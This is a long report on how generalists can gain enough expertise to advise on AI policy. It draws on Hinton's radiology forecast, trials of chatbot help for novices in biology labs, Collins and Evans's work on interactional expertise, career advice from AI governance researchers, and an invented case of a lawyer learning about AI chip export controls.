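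A dispute over Canadian breast screening shows that it can be hard to tell who is working outside their field. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* criticizes the national guideline panel for having kidney specialists as chairs in 2011 and 2018 and for including no radiologist, oncologist or breast surgeon, and calls this epistemic trespassing. But deciding whom to screen also depends on statistics about large populations, in which radiologists may have no special training, so a panel made up only of radiologists would also have had a gap.

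### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, he expected AI to do better because it would learn from broader experience than any doctor has.

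Hinton knew as much as anyone about how neural networks learn to recognise images. But his advice about training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, whether hospitals would let software work alone, and how many scans patients would need. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AI will soon read images better than people do, but knows nothing about the other three points and gives each a 50% chance of turning out as the advice requires. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 × 0.5³, or about 12%, so this person should have little confidence in the advice despite being nearly sure about the technology.

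The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling. He and his co-authors later examined it for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep for at least the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take, using live images during medical procedures, and overruling the software when they had information it lacked. The economists were also outsiders to radiology, but they did better than Hinton by asking what the job involved.

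In May 2025 Hinton conceded part of the mistake, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The narrower forecast was much closer to his own field, but he still got the timing wrong.

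Radiologists have remained in demand. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and an economist told Fortune that there is a "huge shortage". The shortage would be worse if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One of them helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. An ageing population also needs more medical care, which a forecast based only on the technology would miss.

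AI has nevertheless become very useful for reading images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and estimated the risk of cancer, which determined whether one or two of them read the image. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

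Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and women without cancer were equally likely to get a correct all-clear in both. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a 12% difference that could easily be chance. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, because the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

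These figures work out to about 76 more cancers found at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer found in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms for a long time, if ever. How much women benefit from finding them is a question for cancer epidemiologists, and a computer scientist who looked only at the detection rate might not think to ask it.

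The trial fits Hinton's revised forecast better than his original one, because radiologists read the images in both groups. It did not test whether AI could replace them.

### Chatbots in the biology laboratory

Judging whether chatbots could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work also takes knowledge from several fields. Machine-learning researchers know what the models can do, biologists know what the work requires, and specialists in clinical trials know how to test whether the help makes a difference.

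Early exercises had no control group. In 2023, students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour questioning chatbots about pandemic risks. The chatbots gave worrying answers, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots had added. In 2024, the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each ran a study comparing people who had chatbots with people who had only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant overall benefit from the chatbots.

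Those studies tested written work, such as planning and finding information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such tests leave out the physical skills laboratory work requires. Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

Meanwhile, AI was improving quickly on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even with o3, a novice might work much less well than a virologist, because biologists also rely on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples sterile and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy.

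Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without instruction. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading chatbots. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But those with chatbots tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

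Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Yet 55% of participants without chatbots managed to grow and maintain cells, far more than the researchers had expected, so beginners can achieve more without a mentor than some people had thought.

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table compares their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

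| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work but were the furthest off, possibly because people with years of practice forget how hard it is to begin. With so few virologists, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. All three groups overestimated how much chatbots would help.

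On computer-based tasks the result was very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on most of the tests that allowed a comparison. The two studies came out in the same month and do not contradict each other, since one tested laboratory work and the other work at a computer. A policy adviser who had read only one could easily have given a government the wrong impression.

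A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, warns that the trial may understate what AI can do, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use it well. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable. The trial provides a baseline for later studies but is a poor guide to how much chatbots can help novices now.

### Warning signs of shallow breadth

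An argument that cites no current specialist work is one warning sign. Reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn had ignored psychologists' research in his 2011 book about disgust. He replied that his question was purely philosophical, which amounts to saying that psychology had nothing relevant to add. Someone who cites the 2025 laboratory trial as proof that today's chatbots are harmless has read specialist work but has not kept up with it.

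It is also a bad sign if someone cannot state a specialist's best objection to their view. In 2016, a radiologist could have told Hinton that reading images was only part of the job. An employer can check for this by asking a candidate for the best objection, then asking a specialist whether the answer is fair. A candidate who passes may still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, worried participants and sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed.

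An argument that relies on one analogy deserves suspicion. Hinton's comparison of radiologists to a coyote that has already run off a cliff assumes that the profession is doomed, which was the point in dispute. A second analogy, to airline pilots, might have exposed the assumption, because autopilots do much of the flying on a typical journey and airlines still train pilots.

Some mistakes come from answering an easier question than the one that matters. Hinton predicted the future of radiology from progress in reading images, and others used biology test scores to draw conclusions about laboratory work. In both cases, the evidence was good but covered only the part of the job that was easiest to measure.

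Nobody has tested how well these signs predict mistakes. The virologists would probably have passed most of the checks, but their forecasts were the least accurate.

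## How much must an outsider know to be useful to experts?

An outsider can be useful to experts without being able to do their work, but usually has to spend a lot of time talking with them first. Reading shows what a field has published, but not which publications its members take seriously. How much an outsider needs beyond reading depends on the task. Designing a test of an AI system requires much more than briefing a politician about one does.

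### The ladder of expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have classified the kinds of expertise relevant to technical decisions. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes the main kinds, which range from lower to higher levels.

| Rung | What the person has |
|---|---|
| "Beer-mat" knowledge | Enough facts to answer a question in a pub quiz |
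| Popular understanding | What serious journalism and popular books teach |
| Primary source knowledge | Familiarity with the original research papers |
| Interactional expertise | The ability to talk about the field as its practitioners do |
| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the field's work |

The biggest step is from reading papers to interactional expertise. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, explains that the levels below interactional expertise require only what most educated people have, such as fluency in the language and the ability to use a library. Interactional and contributory expertise also require the field's tacit knowledge, which people can't get from reading alone.

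Insiders can't do most of the work in their own field, so an outsider who can't do it may still count as an expert. Collins developed this idea among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. A physicist who designs the mirror suspensions for a detector may never analyse its data, and follows that side of the project by talking to the people who do. Collins says that project managers, peer reviewers and funding committees rely on the same ability, because they judge work they seldom do themselves. On his account, the outsider lacks the specialty that each insider has, but understands the rest of the field much as insiders do.

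### The paper that nobody read

Collins's favourite example of what reading can't teach is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber. Weber had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, but other physicists had come to reject the claim. The paper reported that his old detections matched gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from space. The result looked to an outsider as if it could win a Nobel prize.

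*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) recounts that when Collins asked physicists about Weber's paper, he found he was the only one who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored him, which a reader could not have learned from the paper itself. In 2015 the paper still passed the automatic screening at the main online archive for physics papers.

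Such ignorance can matter for policy. In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that, according to his new theory, the much more expensive detectors then planned were a waste of money. Physicists knew to discount this claim, but an adviser who had only read the published papers would have had trouble telling whether he was right. Detectors of the more expensive type found gravitational waves in 2015.

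But an outsider who knows which papers insiders ignore may still not know which papers are wrong. If Weber's paper had contained a real discovery, the physicists who did not read it would have missed it. During the decades when most AI researchers dismissed neural networks, an outsider who had learned the field's opinions perfectly would have dismissed neural networks too. So an adviser needs to know how insiders formed their opinions as well as what those opinions are.

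### How the imitation game works

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted a parlour game that also inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge from the field sends written questions to two hidden people, an insider who answers naturally and an outsider who pretends to be an insider. If judges can't tell them apart, the outsider has learned to talk like a member of the field.

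Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tried this with colour-blind people. Colour-blind people grow up among people who see colours and constantly talk about them, so they should be able to pass as colour-perceivers. Colour-perceivers seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience, so they should do badly at passing as colour-blind.

The researchers also tested people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing a reference note. Here the people with the unusual ability have spent their lives among people without it, so they should find it easy to pretend they lack it, while people without perfect pitch should find it hard to pretend they have it.

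As predicted, judges could not tell pretenders who had spent a long time around the other group from its real members, but they could identify pretenders who had not. Playing the game in both directions helps rule out the possibility that pretending is simply easy.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had helped run the experiments, and a colleague later argued that the outcome depends heavily on the judges. Colour-perceivers may ask poor questions because they have never had to think about what is distinctive about seeing colour. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that the judge's skill matters, but reply that the pretender must still give plausible answers.

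### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also took the test. He had first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, but had only occasional contact with them until the mid-1990s. For the next ten years he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. He could talk about the physics over dinner, but couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector.

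In the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. None of them identified him. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two chose him as the real physicist. Two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time, so this doesn't show that he was more convincing than the physicist.

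By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, such as whether a detector could separate two signals arriving a second apart. This time Collins compared himself with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each of the 72 answers one to four points without knowing who had written it, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals.

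| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The four gravitational-wave physicists who marked the answers rated Collins's close to those of their colleagues. They rated the astronomers and astrophysicists only just above the social scientists, and on average found both groups' answers little better than "unconvincing". General training in physics did not make up for a lack of knowledge of this field. The best of the astronomers and astrophysicists had learned about gravitational waves from seminars, from papers they read for review and policy committees, and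 from popular science articles.

The social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave everyone about the same marks. To them, every answer sounded expert.

Two physicists from another university marked the answers later. One gave everybody between 17 and 19. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 but gave Collins 19, like the rest. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that the style of the answers played a part. His answers may also have lacked something that physicists in general notice, but one marker is too few to tell.

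Collins's own marking showed that his expertise had become dated. He thought all the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why engineers might build a detector underground. He believed the main benefit was escaping the effects of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

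He could fix mistakes like this with a short conversation, but keeping up with the people was harder. When the first gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he knew about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. Without knowing the senders, he couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

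### Can a fluent outsider judge the work?

Someone who passes a written test may be able to talk well about a field without being able to judge work in it. Collins and Evans excluded mathematical questions from their test, arguing that physicists do not do mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers. The Physics World reviewer doubted this and asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test.

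The 2015 results are some evidence against this, because physicists from neighbouring fields did much worse than Collins. But they were answering questions rather than looking for errors in a paper, and a physicist who doesn't know a field's current opinions might still spot a faulty calculation.

In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins quotes the physicist Alan Sokal, who was struck by Collins's skills in physics but thought that anyone studying how culture and science together shape a theory would need to know almost as much as the researchers. Collins replies that his own kind of sociology turned out not to require that much knowledge, though he admits that it might have.

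There is some evidence that he could judge answers as well as talk, and recognising a good answer is a large part of what a reviewer does. When he marked the 2015 answers, he put the gravitational-wave physicists 10 points ahead of the astronomers and astrophysicists, while the specialist markers put them 8 points ahead.

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, gives a better idea of what this kind of judgment can do. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of it. LIGO was an American project that was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise almost as far as LIGO needed, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide most of the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique LIGO would rely on to increase its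 laser light. Barish said no, and agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he thought dealing with it would be routine engineering.

Collins had found a real gap in the argument, but he did not conclude that he should have a say in the decision, because Barish had to take responsibility for it. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Interactional expertise seems much more useful for asking specialists hard questions than for overruling their answers.

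### Can people learn a practice by talking about it?

Some philosophers doubt that talk can be separated from practice at all. Selinger and Mix (2004) argue in *On interactional expertise* that Collins misunderstands the body's role in knowledge. In this view, people understand words such as "heavy" or "behind" because they have bodies that lift things and face one way. A fluent outsider would then be drawing on physical experience without noticing.

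The two sides have argued over Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to touch. Critics object that she doesn't show that bodies are unnecessary, because she still had one and used it to make sense of what she heard. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, by Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), Collins concedes that his evidence shows less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he maintains that a very limited body is enough, and that researchers should study how much people can learn as their physical experience decreases.

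Collins and Evans had tried to find that limit with people who lost their sight in early childhood. A sighted judge asked one of them how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has landed on the line or a millimetre outside it. The blind participant answered that players seldom stand level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a difference of one millimetre. Collins and Evans had expected the blind participants to fail at some point, and were surprised when they did not.

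Arsal, Suss and colleagues later ran their own version of the game, described in *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021). They asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once as if they belonged to the other group. Judges then read the descriptions one at a time. This design removed two weaknesses of the earlier game, in which judges wrote their own questions, some harder than others, and some people played several roles. The researchers found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by being immersed in the group.

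Talk may not be the best way to learn. Collins and Evans agree that seeing or doing the work helps, and say that an outsider who gets the chance would be a fool not to take it. The dispute over learning through talk matters less for people in AI policy than for philosophers, because people in AI policy can easily try the systems they discuss.

### Less than ten years

A policy adviser who needs to follow machine learning, chip design and arms control cannot spend ten years with each group of specialists. Collins and Evans accept that few people could repeat Collins's fieldwork, and they do not require everyone with interactional expertise to pass an imitation game. They describe degrees of this expertise, from that of blind people, who spend their lives among the sighted, to that of most sociologists, who spend a year or two with the people they study.

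They suggest that people imagine taking the test, ask which questions they would fail, and then ask whether those gaps would spoil the work they want to do. For example, someone who can't explain how a chip encrypts its records may still be able to compare two treaties, but not judge whether a country could forge the records.

*Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a separate, lower category for humanities and social science scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists. These scholars need to know enough to ask questions that make the scientists think about the social effects of their work, but they don't need to become fluent. For most generalists, this level of knowledge is a more realistic aim than fluency, as long as they don't mistake it for the ability to settle a technical dispute.

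Collins and Evans warn against what they call "interactional expertise lite". Their example is parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents cared deeply and some had read a great deal, but they had not spent time among the researchers and could not tell which papers the researchers considered worthless. Selinger and Mix had complained in 2004 that Collins himself defined interactional expertise too loosely, because he put activists, journalists and science administrators on the same level.

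### Three tasks in AI

Collins and Evans have not said which of their levels of expertise particular jobs in AI policy require. Below, this report applies their ideas to those jobs, but nobody has tested its answers.

**Briefing a legislator** requires primary source knowledge and some interactional expertise. An adviser who has only read about AI can explain what a training run is or what a bill would require. Reading is not enough when experts disagree, because the adviser has to know whether a paper represents half the field or one person whom everyone else ignores. The legislator is unlikely to notice a mistake, just as the social scientists in Collins's test could not tell good answers from bad ones.

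Many advisers follow AI much as the astronomers and astrophysicists followed gravitational waves, through seminars, committees and popular articles. That group did badly, so an adviser with this background should be slow to take sides in a technical dispute. It would be safer to ask several insiders who disagree, then tell the legislator who holds which view and why.

The adviser may also have to suggest which fields the legislator should hear from. According to a review in American Scientist, US judges faced this problem in thousands of lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. They had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments and structural chemistry, among others. Breadth helps here because a specialist in any one of these fields might not think of the others.

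**Reviewing a safety evaluation**, a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous or behaves badly, requires full interactional expertise in how people test such systems, because the reviewer has to notice what the written report leaves out. A dangerous model may look harmless, for instance, if the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Someone who talks regularly with testers will know which shortcuts are common and which ones a good team would be embarrassed to take.

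The reviewer, or a colleague, also needs the mathematics that the imitation game left out. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still behave well in all 100 trials of a test about once in 20 attempts, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about a model that millions of people will use. A fluent outsider might miss this, though a statistician could see it at once without ever having worked on AI. The Physics World reviewer's preference for someone with practical experience in a neighbouring field makes more sense here than for briefing a legislator.

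**Designing a safety evaluation** requires contributory expertise, because someone has to write the tasks, run the model and investigate strange results. One person seldom has all the expertise needed, as the trial of chatbots in the biology laboratory illustrates. When specialists share the work, each also needs enough interactional expertise in the others' subjects to notice when a choice in one part of the test ruins another part.

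A generalist could lead such a team without being able to do any of these jobs. Francis Halzen, a theoretical physicist, directed the construction of IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector at the South Pole, although he had no special skill in building instruments. He never went to the South Pole, but he often drove to the laboratory near his university because he needed to talk to the engineers making the parts.

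## How do people who work across fields acquire enough depth?

Experienced advisers mostly tell people who work across fields to study one narrow topic until they can say something new about it, to write from the start, and to show the results to specialists. This fits what psychologists know about learning. But the advice comes mainly from people whose careers went well, and nobody seems to have tested it against an alternative.

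### One topic first

In 2023 Richard Ngo published career advice for people who wanted to work on AI safety. He told newcomers to governance research to pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it. He listed about two dozen topics that he thought still lacked a world expert on how they apply to advanced AI. They included how to detect data centres, how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and where the biggest gaps in US export controls on China are. He thought that within six months, someone with no background in the field could plausibly write something that advanced knowledge of one of these topics.

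A newcomer only has to become an expert on how a topic applies to AI, not match the knowledge of an inspector who has spent 30 years on nuclear safeguards, which nobody can do in six months. Baker's study could add something new because very few people in 2023 had asked what such inspectors could count in a data centre.

Ngo expects people who investigate one topic to branch out gradually into related topics and gain a broader knowledge of the field. He thinks they should do this before they attempt questions of broad strategy, such as how governments should handle advanced AI.

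He also wants more proposals and less analysis. He argues that even a very successful model of a big question might raise his confidence in a claim from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, while one plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. The comparison is a little unfair, since knowing which plan is better takes some analysis. But drafting a proposal is good training, because a person who proposes activity logs for chips has to decide who will read them and what happens if a log is missing.

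Brundage puts more weight on breadth. He warns that people who read the same things as everyone else will say the same things, and that many explore too little. But he says people also need a niche, a topic they were the first or the best to tackle, to avoid becoming dilettantes with "no substance". He advises students to explore other disciplines while they can, because it is hard to learn the foundations of a distant field alongside a full-time job.

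He also expects diminishing returns from each technical skill. Someone who has never written code will gain a lot from learning the basics and less from each month after that. A sensible plan would therefore be to learn the basics of several neighbouring subjects, then spend most of the remaining time on the niche.

Current programmes combine the two approaches. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a three-month programme at an AI governance research organisation in London. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then spend about ten weeks on one project with a supervisor, producing something such as a report, article or blog post. They gain breadth from weekly seminars and sessions with experts. Arcadia Impact runs a part-time programme for mid-career professionals, who write policy papers in small teams, working eight hours a week for 12 weeks. In 80,000 Hours'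 *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, recorded in May 2026, Todd recommends a crash course that begins with 11 readings, followed by a piece of work to show employers.

The organisers have therefore kept Ngo's single topic and written product, but they have added supervision and more breadth at the start, and they allow half the time or less. His list of topics is more dated. Researchers have since written a great deal about finding data centres and checking what chips are doing, so a newcomer now has much more to read before saying anything new. Six months is probably still realistic for newer or narrower questions.

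### Writing before knowing enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more detailed procedure in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He organises his learning around writing and reads only what the writing requires. His example is the claim that human life has become steadily better throughout history.

1. He picks a claim that would be important if true and might be true.
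2. He reads a little, usually one to three of the best-known works on the subject. Here he read parts of two books by the psychologist Steven Pinker and looked for critics, who mostly disputed what Pinker said about hunter-gatherers.
3. He writes down a bold answer and defends it, long before he feels qualified to have one. He wrote that life had improved throughout history and that hunter-gatherers had been very violent.
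4. He lists the weaknesses in his case. All his charts came from books that might be biased, he had only skimmed the critics, and hunter-gatherers' lives had other sides than violence.
5. He chooses the smaller question most likely to change his answer and reads about that, skipping around in books and papers to find the parts that matter.
6. He revises the answer or argues for the opposite one. He tried claiming that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that farming had ruined them. He now thinks both versions were wrong.
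7. He repeats steps 3 to 6 many times. His conclusions became narrower, for example that violence among hunter-gatherers was high but probably got worse after farming began, before it eventually declined.
8. When he can no longer easily find faults, he shows a draft to people he knows, then to experts and the public.

Karnofsky writes so early because large questions break up into too many small ones to study them all. Whether life has improved, for example, depends on the measure and the period. Ten measures and five periods would give 50 questions, each with its own literature. Once he had written out his case, he could see that another chart of the last few centuries would hardly affect it, while evidence about hunter-gatherers might overturn it.

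A person who starts with an answer may look only for evidence that supports it. Karnofsky argues the other side to guard against this, but he says that spotting weaknesses and changing sides are among the hardest parts of his method, and that people who already know something about an area can be much better at spotting weaknesses. Newcomers are therefore likely to do worst at the step the method depends on most, so they should probably ask a specialist for criticism much earlier than he does.

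### Checking one claim thoroughly

In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Karnofsky recommends occasionally suspending trust in others and investigating one claim until one can keep up with the experts on it. Nobody can investigate everything this way, and Karnofsky says that 99% of what he believes rests on trusting other people.

He did this at GiveWell with the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual argument is that a review of randomised trials found that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, and that a net costs a few dollars.

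Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. In some trials, staff visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities do not do. The latest trial ended in 2001, and all of them tested an older kind of net that people had to re-treat with insecticide. Nets might do less good now if people use them less, malaria has become rarer, or mosquitoes have developed resistance.

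He and his colleagues looked for data on all three possibilities and visited places where charities were handing out nets. Some people told them that malaria had fallen wherever charities had distributed nets. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim came from a model whose makers had assumed that nets reduce malaria, so the evidence was circular.

The original claim mostly held up. Karnofsky thought that people used their nets properly about 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, though he was still worried about insecticide resistance. This investigation left him with less doubt than most of GiveWell's did.

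The main benefit is learning whom to trust. Karnofsky studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then relies on them for the rest. This partly solves a generalist's problem of choosing between experts who disagree. The method can still fail, because he may misunderstand the part he studied, or an excellent expert may never have looked at that part. He therefore looks for people who discuss it thoughtfully and with an open mind, and does not require them to agree with him.

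Karnofsky also uses a check that takes much less work. When one person criticises another for saying something, he sometimes finds the original and reads it carefully, and he has been surprised by how often the critic misrepresented it. A policy adviser could read the original source in the same way for the most important claim in any briefing.

### What practice and feedback can teach

Coding and replication expose people's errors. Someone who tries to reproduce a published result and gets a different number knows that something is wrong, even if their explanation sounded convincing. Ngo recommends replicating papers to people who want to do technical research, and tells junior researchers to assume that their conceptual ideas are useless until they have turned them into code or proofs. Brundage asks for less from people in policy work. He would like them to be comfortable installing a program,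 know a little Python, and above all experiment with AI systems.

Karnofsky wishes he had time to rebuild an important AI experiment himself, then change parts of it to see what happens. This would teach him more than following the published procedure, because he would learn which steps matter.

Writing exposes gaps in understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Reading can also feel more effective than it is. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who read a passage over and over remembered 40% of it a week later, while those who spent most of the same time trying to recall it remembered 61%. The rereaders had been more confident that they would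 remember it.

An essay can be fluent and still be wrong, so a writer also needs specialists' criticism. Brundage has learned that feedback often has more truth than he first thought when it seemed wrong, and he suggests waiting before responding to such feedback. He also recommends publishing short, informal pieces as well as papers, because the short pieces bring reactions sooner.

In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined hundreds of experimental results and found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. They thought feedback worked less well when it drew people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. A newcomer would therefore do better to ask an engineer "Which step is wrong?" than "Am I good enough to work on this?"

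People who work inside an AI company or government office gain tacit knowledge, such as which problems worry their colleagues and when a decision is about to be made. Brundage thinks many policy papers are of little use because they come out too early or too late, and insiders can more easily see when one would help. But insiders have less freedom to choose their subjects and publish their views. Fellows in GovAI's Applied Track get some experience of such work through projects for GovAI or partner organisations, which have included the UK's AI Security Institute.

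Psychologists use the term "deliberate practice" for work on specific weaknesses, with exercises at the edge of a person's ability and prompt feedback. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues estimated that it explained 26% of the differences in performance in games such as chess and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions may be so low partly because performance there is hard to measure.

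Policy advice is hard to learn through practice. A programmer finds out within seconds that a program has crashed, but someone who recommends an export rule may wait years for the results and never learn what would have happened without it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and feedback lets them learn those patterns. An adviser can therefore become good at reading chip specifications through practice, but should be much more cautious about a feeling that a policy will work, even after 20 years in the job.

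### An invented example: a lawyer learns about chips

Suppose a trade lawyer with no technical training has six months to learn enough about AI chips to advise a legislator on export controls. This example uses real chips and reading material, but the lawyer and her tests are invented.

She starts with the regulations, which she already knows how to read. *Chips, China and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) covers US controls on China since 2016, their cost to American companies and the difficulty of getting allies to join. She learns from Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the United States has to restrict sales to dozens of countries to prevent misuse and smuggling. She also reads *Chip War* by Chris Miller, a historian described in Noahpinion as the person best placed to explain the controls to the public.

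Within two weeks she has chosen a question. In 2023 the United States based its main limit on AI chips largely on how fast they do arithmetic, and she wants to know whether such a limit would stop a Chinese company from running advanced AI models. At first she thinks it would, because she reasons that a chip too slow to train a model must also be too slow to run one.

She finds a weakness in this when she reads 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with a researcher who studies the chips behind AI. Heim explains that arithmetic speed is a narrow measure, because chips also need enough memory and have to move data in and out of it quickly. She compares two Nvidia chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay below the limit, does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory about 20% faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared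 with 3,350.

To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes, the H100 can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 60, or about 56 tokens a second for one user, while the H20 can produce about 67. The lawyer changes position and writes that the H20 is the better chip for running models.

Next she rents an H100 from a cloud company and runs a freely available model on it. Her first result is far below 56 tokens a second. She discovers that she has stored each weight in twice as many bytes as necessary, so the model takes up 120 gigabytes and does not fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. The software has put part of it in the computer's much slower memory. After she fixes this, the speed is close to what she calculated.

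In the third month, she shows her memo to an engineer who runs models professionally. The engineer points out that a data centre serves many users at once, and the chip can read the weights once for all of them. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the H100 may be nearly seven times as fast. The lawyer repeats her test with 32 requests at a time, and the total output rises many times over. Her third answer is that the limit greatly hampers training and large services but does little to stop someone from running a model for a few users.

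Renting the chip also leads the lawyer to an idea the engineer did not have. A customer abroad could use a chip without possessing it, as she did, and a rule that covered only shipments would miss this. Heim points out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip is much harder to control once it has left the country. The lawyer therefore drafts a separate rule for cloud companies.

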